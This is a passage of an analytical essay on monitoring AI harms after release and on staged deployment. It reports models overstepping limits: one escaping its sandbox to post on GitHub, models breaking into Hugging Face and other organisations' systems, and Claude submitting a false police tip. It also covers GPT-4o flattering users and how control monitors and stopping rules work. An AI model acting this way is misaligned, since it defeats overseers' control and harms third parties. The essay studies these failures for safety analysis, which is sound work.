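Incident databases have the opposite problem. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect harms largely from news reports, so they record outcomes but not exposure. A rise in incidents might mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Disproportionality analysis might help, since it doesn't need exposure data. If fraud makes up 20% of the incidents involving one model and 5% of those involving others, the difference is probably worth investigating. But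 news reports often don't name the model, and famous companies attract more coverage.

Nobody has a good background rate for most harms from AI either. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 45,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect. Some of them will have discussed suicide with the chatbot, and those conversations may be disturbing, but they can't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered the rate. A 5% change would mean about 2,250 more or fewer deaths a year. To detect it reliably, researchers would have to follow about 70 million users and 70 million similar people without the chatbot for a year, and compare their death records. Many of the harms people expect from AI, such as fraud, bad medical decisions and poor schooling, are already common, so they look more like the heart attacks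 caused by rofecoxib than the rare bowel obstruction caused by RotaShield.

Incident rates can't be calculated for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody knows how much they are used. The developer may know that a model has been downloaded a million times, but one download can sit unused while another serves a million customers. Users can also copy, alter and rename the model, and the developer receives no logs of its use. If 20 incidents come to light, nobody can tell whether they occurred in a million conversations or a trillion. Companies that host open models could report how much each one is used, which would help, but their counts would leave out people who run models privately, probably including most of those who want to hide what they are doing.

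| What the test needs | Vaccine | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined outcome | Diagnosis in medical records | Dangerous answers, but rarely injuries | Neither, except through news or police reports |
| Background rate | Past medical records | An older model's rate of dangerous answers | Usually none |
| Exposure | Doses given | Users and conversations | Unknown |

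### Monitoring AI medical devices

Medical AI is easier to monitor after release because hospitals keep records of what happens to patients. It also falls under existing reporting rules. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. But someone has to notice the connection first. When a program that reads brain scans misses a bleed, the hospital may just record a missed diagnosis without linking it to the program.

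According to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), radiology tools make up about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised, and most of those in use lack robust performance monitoring. Hospitals that do monitor mostly check small samples of old cases by hand. Fang and colleagues instead have five other models read each brain scan and warn the radiologist if they disagree with the main model. In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, the warnings improved accuracy when the main model reported a bleed, but when it reported none and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the benefit. The method gives an immediate signal, before the patient's outcome is known, but it can't catch an error that all the models share.

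FDA staff have recommended monitoring after deployment. Tazbaz and Nicol describe a plan in *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, but it is a voluntary guide. Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring as a condition of deployment.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems used in hiring, education and policing. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to monitor them after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Providers of medical devices file most of these reports under the EU's older device rules instead.

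In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Guidance on how to write a monitoring plan is due by September 2027.

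It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats them as in force for many regulated products since August 2026, because the postponement doesn't mention them. But the postponement does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the two articles seem to bind no one in the meantime. The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025 but had still not published the final version in the summer of 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

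A separate duty does apply, and it is the one that matters most for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

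Companies still have a lot of room to decide which incidents are reportable. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about one security incident, although the AI Office knew of it. It adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

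*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. More than a year after the reporting duty took effect, the regulator still had to ask for the number of incidents. The duty doesn't cover how much each model is used, although EU law already makes large online platforms publish how many users they have. If AI companies had to report the number of conversations or agent tasks for each model alongside its incidents, the AI Office could at least calculate an incident rate.

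## How AI developers release models

Before a drug trial starts, the researchers write down who will receive the drug, what they will measure and what would make them stop. AI developers mostly make these choices for themselves, and they learn far more from some releases than from others. To tell a designed experiment from simple caution, it helps to ask who was exposed to the model first, what the developer measured, whether there was a comparison group, whether the developer fixed a stopping rule in advance, whether it could undo the release, and on what basis it widened access.

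### GPT-2: a bigger model every few months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It published the weights in four sizes over nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Size of the published model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
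| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was more like raising the dose in a phase 1 trial than enrolling more patients, because each model was roughly two or three times as large as the one before, and anyone in the world could download it on the first day. OpenAI also found an easy way to help researchers learn without adding exposure. In May 2019 it published samples of text from all four sizes, so researchers could start building detectors for the largest model's writing before anyone outside OpenAI could run it.

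OpenAI could withhold the next size of GPT-2 but couldn't recall the sizes it had already published. It had no comparison group and hadn't announced what level of misuse would cancel the next release. In November 2019 it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weak reassurance because a developer has no logs of what people do with downloaded weights. The delay had also lost much of its purpose by then, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

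### Learning from failures in use

OpenAI's general argument for releasing models in steps is called iterative deployment. In a recent version, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, so a developer should also let a limited group use it under close monitoring. When something goes wrong, the developer pauses access, turns the failure into a new test, and fixes the problem before widening access.

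In 2026, some OpenAI staff used a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub.

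The existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor and restored limited access.

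This is learning by doing, with few people exposed, and it seems to have worked. But the replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to failures like these. It provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also reports that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but not how many tasks the model did in that time. This result would justify much more confidence if the model had done a few million tasks than if it had done a few hundred.

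OpenAI also could not completely undo the leak. It closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked method was a faster way to train a small language model and hurt nobody, but a technique for breaking into computers would have been just as impossible to recall.

### When users like the harmful version

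OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, had more elements of an experiment than most AI releases do. OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the new version, and ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the update, but some of the staff thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched the update because of the users' positive reactions.

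The new version turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had no test for this behaviour before launch.

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | OpenAI completed it |
| Sunday 27 | The problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
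| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours |

The A/B test failed because it measured approval, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train this update. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it favored a model trained partly to earn them. Testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A harm budget or a sequential test would also have failed if it had used only the A/B test's measures.

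The rollout also took only two days, while the problem took about three to become clear, so by then everyone had the update. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the release to 1% of them for a few more days would have exposed only about 5 million. But that would have helped only if OpenAI had looked at something other than users' approval, since the A/B test had already given the model to a small group without revealing the fault.

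OpenAI restored the old version in a day, which is fast, but that didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is the judgement of people who tried the model. This gives doubters inside the company more weight, but leaves open how many of them it takes to stop a launch and how worried they have to be.

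### Trusted users first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public, because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model.

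Glasswing limited the danger from misuse because Anthropic chose who could use the model. This also meant that Anthropic could learn very little about misuse from it, since good behaviour by organisations that want to protect their software is almost no evidence about what criminals would do.

It could reveal more about whether the model itself behaves recklessly, since such behavior depends less on the user's motives. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could still mean almost 100 cases daily. Anthropic urged the Glasswing organisations not to run the model unmonitored.

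The programme's main purpose was to give defenders a head start. The delay reduces the harm a later release would do but doesn't reveal how large that harm is, so it isn't exploration. The delay's value depends on how quickly people fix the flaws.

What made the wider release acceptable to Anthropic seems to have been the new safeguards more than anything that happened among the first users. Passing risky requests to a weaker model is a sensible precaution, and it resembles the conservative bandit's habit of going back to a baseline with a known record. It works only for requests that the safeguards recognise as risky. Anthropic hosts Fable 5, so it can also tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. (Economists might classify Glasswing as a beta test, in which a few early users try a product before its wider sale.)

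### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its learning about the model's harms before release. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released.

OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. Even this version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time. The researchers also compared it with other companies' open-weight models and concluded that it added little to the dangerous abilities people could already get from those. In August OpenAI published both models to everyone at once.

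The release had no stages, which isn't necessarily a fault. If a developer can't withdraw a model and mostly can't see how people use it, releasing it to a small group first has few of the usual benefits. Waiting for laboratory results and then releasing the model to everyone or to no one is close to the strategy that follows from option value theory.

Comparing new models with existing open models is more worrying when used as a general rule. Suppose each new open model may be up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. If ten releases in a row each reached that limit, the last would be 63% more dangerous than the most dangerous open model available before the first.

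### Exposure begins inside the company

Long before the public gets a model, the developer's own staff may be using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment. To move from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail:

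| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments, with no internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's chat system, its source code and its internal systems | The model's own good behaviour, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Many kinds of users, tasks and surroundings | The model's own good behaviour, automatic filters, investigation afterwards |

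OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk. Relatively few people are involved, but the model can now affect the systems the company uses to build and run all its models. The number of agent tasks is a better measure of this exposure than the number of users, which would badly understate it. Even at the research stage, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem.

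OpenAI has staff use a model before release partly to learn how it behaves in real work, and it considers what it learns when deciding on the release. For its most capable models, it also reviews the alerts from staff use. This should be a good way to find out whether an agent ignores restrictions. It is much less informative about misuse, because employees are unlikely to use a model under review to commit fraud, or to use it the way a lonely teenager might.

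The closest thing to a proper stopping rule is in the research stage, where a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A single event is enough, as in the simplest breakdown model. OpenAI also has a central switch that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why the automatic rule matters more than the switch. During training, an agent found a limited connection to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after somebody knew about the problem, and a faster switch doesn't help while people are deciding whether to use it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

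Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. The bandit models leave out the resources that learning requires, since their gamblers see each payoff automatically.

OpenAI also ties release to what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

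OpenAI sets these levels in advance, but they are based on abilities shown in tests, so they don't specify how much harm in actual use would stop a release. The word "sufficiently" also leaves a lot open to interpretation. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Outsiders have seen little of the internal stages. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how companies use their own models. It recommends continuous assessments by evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

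### When the test does the damage

Theories of learning by waiting usually assume that evidence can be gathered safely in the laboratory. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had reduced its models' safeguards for an internal cybersecurity test so that it could measure their full hacking ability. During the test, the models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The test itself therefore exposed Hugging Face to harm from the models, although it was neither using them nor taking part in the test.

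Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. In a testing partner's cybersecurity exercises, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, it realised that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

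Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. A useful incident rate would count only transcripts in which Claude could have broken into an outside system. Four in 481 million is not such a rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched far beyond the exercises where it expected trouble, and Claude may have had no outside system to break into in many of those transcripts.

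Anthropic considers this kind of misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right about break-ins, but milder misbehaviour can happen without such instructions. Anthropic's October disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a password-like token. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

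One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It reached a site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it might have information about a case. The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

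The tip did little damage, more because it was labeled as spam on the receiving end than because of any safeguard at Anthropic. The public had been using Haiku 4.5 for nine months by then, but that record had not prepared Anthropic for what the model would do when left to invent its own tasks on real websites.

The time it took for these problems to come to light varied enormously:

| Event | Time until it came to light |
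|---|---|
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | Within 15 minutes |
| GPT-4o update flatters users | About 3 days |
| Claude submits a false tip | 81 days until the police knew |
| Claude breaks into a system in January 2026 | About 7 months |

Anthropic had the transcripts of the January incident all along. So a developer can record everything a model does and still have a long detection delay, because a person or program has to check the right records.

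### Fourteen days before the next step

Developers also use new models to help build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines possible legislation that would include a speed limit on this process. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier".

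The wait applies to only one kind of use, so it resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to adopt a technology one use at a time, leaving the most dangerous until last. If staff use the model for other work during the wait, Anthropic could learn something about it before letting it influence the next generation of models.

How much Anthropic could learn in 14 days is less clear. That is enough time for a round of tests and for monitoring to catch obvious misbehaviour. But two of the four problems in the table above took much longer to surface, so finding no problems in 14 days wouldn't be strong evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The wait would be more useful if Anthropic decided beforehand what to look for and which findings would extend it.

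Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid automation, AI would take over all of AI research about two weeks later than otherwise. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delay is about two months. Lifland would like a longer wait but thinks 14 days is also good practice. These estimates don't cover how likely a developer is to discover a dangerous fault during the extra time, which is what matters for exploration.

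Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may well make the model safer by giving the company time to prepare, but it doesn't test anything on users.

### Does a staged release add anything?

There is a good case that staged release matters less than it seems to. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so even a full release adds little capability at once. And if a developer tests a model thoroughly before release, leaves a margin for abilities the tests may have missed, makes its safeguards hard to evade and monitors for misuse, it should have dealt with most of the problems that a small first release might reveal.

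The reply is that developers don't yet do these things well enough. OpenAI's tests missed both GPT-4o's flattery and the long-running model's tendency to get around restrictions, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. The argument about small jumps is also weaker now that models have reached the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and OpenAI to classify Astra as Critical.

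This reply is right about testing, but it can't be extended to monitoring without undermining itself. A small release reveals a fault only if someone notices the fault. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 new models have a serious fault. Tests before release catch some of them, and a small first release may catch some of the rest:

| Share of faults that tests catch | Share of the rest that a small release catches | Faulty models reaching everyone without staging | With staging |
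|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 50 | 45 |

Staged release helps most in the middle row, where the tests are mediocre and the monitoring is good. In the bottom row, it barely helps developers find faults, although it still limits how many people those faults affect in the meantime. A developer with poor monitoring should therefore improve it before relying on staged release to find faults.

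When a model is first released, limiting what it can do may be more useful than limiting the number of users. A developer could reserve the option to train the model further, and the software that lets it act as a powerful agent, for people it trusts or can monitor closely. This concentrates monitoring on the uses where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Design, caution or a shortage of chips

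By the six questions, the cases compare as follows. (None of the developers is known to have announced in advance how much harm in use would halt the release.)

| Case | First exposed | What the developer measured | Comparison group | Could it undo the release? | What decided the widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone | Signs of misuse, ease of detection | None | No | OpenAI's judgement |
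| Long-running model | Some OpenAI staff | Misbehaviour during tasks | Replays of earlier failures | Mostly | New tests and safeguards |
| GPT-4o update | A small number of users | Mainly approval | Users of the old version | Within about a day | Users' approval |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Selected organisations | Software flaws, reckless behaviour | None known | Yes | Apparently, new safeguards |
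| gpt-oss | Anyone | Dangerous abilities after hostile training | Existing models | No | No stages |

The long-running model is the best example of designed exploration, despite the weak replay test, because OpenAI exposed few people to it, looked for harm and changed the model in response. The test of the GPT-4o update had a better comparison but measured the wrong thing. GPT-2's release had some elements of an experiment, mainly the increasing model sizes and the early samples. Glasswing was largely caution combined with help for defenders. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also mostly caution, at least until the company says what could lengthen it.

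Some releases happen in stages only because the developer lacks the capacity to serve everyone at once. In February 2025 OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that the company had run out of graphics chips and would extend access to cheaper subscriptions once more arrived. People who pay that much aren't typical users, so their experience was a poor guide to everyone else's.

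A developer could easily turn such a shortage into an experiment. If it has capacity for only a tenth of its subscribers, it can choose them by lottery instead of by price. The subscribers still waiting then form a comparison group, and none of them waits longer than the shortage requires.

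## How much trouble-free use is enough

A lottery would give the developer a fair comparison, but it wouldn't determine how long the trial should run before everyone else gets access. Suppose a model has handled a million conversations and, as far as the developer can tell, harmed nobody. Whether that is enough depends on whether the developer wants to estimate an upper limit on how often the model causes harm, be confident about a particular amount of future use, or have enough evidence that collecting more wouldn't be worthwhile.

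### A limit on the rate of harm

If a model causes harm in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of *n* conversations in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a million clean conversations. Concluding that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit would require a prior. The rule assumes that the developer chose the number of conversations in advance. A developer who checks repeatedly needs the stopping boundaries described earlier.

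At a billion conversations a day, a rate of 3 in a million allows 3,000 harms a day. To lower the limit to one harm a day, the developer would need 3 billion conversations without harm, or three days of full release. Gathering enough evidence to justify a full release would therefore require about as much exposure as the release itself.

Underreporting weakens the limit further. If only 6% of harms reach the developer, as with side effects of drugs, a million conversations without a report provide only as much evidence as 60,000 conversations without a harm. The upper limit then rises to 50 harms per million conversations, or 50,000 a day.

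Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it would require data on nearly a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that such cars are safe before they go on sale.

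*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, describes the general problem for software that must almost never fail, such as the controls of an airliner. Aviation rules call for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the level of safety that people can demonstrate, but not by enough.

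Regulators have mostly worked around this limit. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation authorities ask for proof that software's makers followed strict practices, not for statistical proof that the software is safe. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development practices and independent checks, including statistical tests.

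Strong evidence from before the release can reduce the number of miles needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the parts of a prior that they can defend, then calculates with the most pessimistic prior that fits. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than the target. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 10% on the car being only just worse than the target, because that is the hardest failure to detect. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The car can reach those odds by driving 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. This reduction depends on the assessor being 90% sure, before the car drives those miles, that it is far safer than the target.

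### A confidence horizon

Someone deciding whether to run a fleet for another year mainly wants to know how likely the fleet is to get through that year without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right question to ask early in a release, rather than the rate of harm. The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which past trouble-free use supports a stated probability of no mishap.

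Their calculation starts with a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all and would never cause a mishap. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system would fail. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system gets through *n* uses without a mishap, its chance of getting through another *kn* as well is *x* to the power *k* + 1. After *n* clean uses, the probability of no mishap in the next *kn* is therefore

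$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

Nobody knows *x*, so Bishop and colleagues use whichever value makes the result lowest. For *P* = 92% and *k* = 5, that value is about 0.69, meaning a fault that causes a mishap about once in every 2.7*n* uses. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a rarer one would probably not cause one for a while longer. In this worst case, there is a 5.7% chance that the system is faulty despite its clean record, and an 84% chance that a faulty system will fail within the next 5*n* uses. Multiplying these gives a 4.8% chance of a mishap, so the probability of no mishap is just over 95%.

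A developer with this prior and a million clean conversations could therefore expect, with 95% confidence, to get through 5 million more. A less confident developer gets a much shorter horizon:

| Further use, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
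| 0.04 | 7% | 53% |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. A developer who is 92% sure that a system has no dangerous fault is already at least 92% sure that it will never cause a mishap, and the clean record raises this to 95% only for a limited number of further uses. With a prior that treats every rate of harm as equally likely, the chance that the same number of further uses will also be clean is only 50%. After a million clean conversations, the developer could then be 95% sure of about 53,000 more without a mishap, instead of 5 million.

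Such high priors have been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues mention the first control software for the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy the rocket even though its makers had spent heavily on developing and checking it.

### How growth uses up the horizon

The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. With a constant number of cars, a trouble-free year supports another five years. If the fleet starts from nothing and grows by the same number of cars each month, total use rises with the square of the time. Reaching six times the past use then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. The horizon is therefore only 1.45 times the time already elapsed, so a trouble-free year supports about another 17 months.

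AI products can grow much faster than that. If exposure doubles every month, total use always takes about 2.6 months to reach six times its current level. Each month's use is about as large as all earlier use combined, so a longer clean record doesn't give the developer a longer horizon.

A sudden expansion shortens the horizon immediately. In one of the paper's examples, a fleet has grown steadily for five years without a mishap and has a horizon of 7.2 years. Doubling production would cut the horizon to 5.8 years, and quadrupling it would cut the horizon to 4.5 years. After the quadrupling, the horizon would take about three more years without a mishap to return to 7.2 years.

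The drop is much larger when a product goes from a trial to general use. Suppose 1,000 people test a model for ten weeks without a mishap. With *k* = 5, this record supports another 50 weeks of testing by the same people. If the developer opens the model to 100,000 people, the same record supports only three and a half days of use.

Expanding use in steps, slowly at first, reduces the drop in the horizon. Bishop and colleagues imagine five self-driving vehicles that run for two years at a closed site, such as a mine. If the maker then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls from ten years to about ten months. If the maker adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15 months.

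The method works best for a vehicle that does a simple job in a controlled place. It assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, but AI developers change both all the time. A developer can apply the old version's record of trouble-free use to a new version only with good evidence that the update made nothing worse.

The method also needs a system that could plausibly never cause harm, which rules out any chatbot with millions of users. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no dangerous fault" with "a very low rate of mishaps". If the developer is confident that a model harms at most one person in 100 million conversations, the difference between the two hardly matters over the next million conversations, which would add at most a 1% chance of harm. Over the next billion, the same rate would produce about ten harms. The horizon can therefore guide the first steps of a chatbot's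 release but not its general use, and even then a single mishap cancels it.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, rejects this way of building confidence. In his *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that using early mishap-free driving to justify more driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect", the starting point of the confidence horizon, and to releasing software updates in phases. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), add that it is unsafe to remove the human driver in order to test whether a car is safe.

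The numbers partly support him. Over a million miles, a 5% limit on the chance of a death allows almost five times the risk from average human drivers. Over 100 million miles, the same limit is far stricter than human driving, since human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of causing at least one death. A fixed confidence level such as 95% is therefore most lenient over short distances, which is where a new fleet starts.

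Koopman proposes relying on a safety case instead of mileage. Koopman (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) bases the decision to deploy on testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. Operating the system still provides evidence, but mainly about whether the claims in the safety case are true.

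Testing a safeguard directly can be much faster than counting injuries. Suppose the safety case for a chatbot claims that a filter stops 99.9% of requests for help with fraud, and that one in 10,000 of the requests that get through leads to a victim. By the rule of three, the developer can check the claim about the filter with 3,000 such requests, if the filter stops them all. The claimed rate of harm is one victim per 10 million requests, so checking it by counting victims would take 30 million requests without a victim. A filter that failed the test would also give the developer a reason to halt the release before anyone lost money.

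The weak point is the estimate of how often a missed request leads to a victim. If it is one in ten instead of the expected one in 10,000, the harm will be a thousand times worse than expected even if the filter works exactly as claimed. Bishop and colleagues say that relating such early signs to actual accidents is a major concern for self-driving cars too. A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers thought of.

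The two sides are closer than they look, because the obvious basis for a 92% prior is a good safety case. But Bishop and colleagues think a clean record can justify expansion within a chosen limit on risk, whereas Koopman wants the argument for safety to be sound before the public takes part. Koopman seems right about systems like general-purpose AI models, for which nobody can defend such a high prior. No safety case is ever complete, though, so developers who follow his advice will still learn some things from public use, and if they use the confidence horizon, they at least have to state how much risk they are taking.

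### When more evidence isn't worth its cost

A limit on harm and a confidence horizon both require someone to choose a number, such as 95%. Decision theory avoids this by weighing the downsides of gathering more evidence against what that evidence could change.

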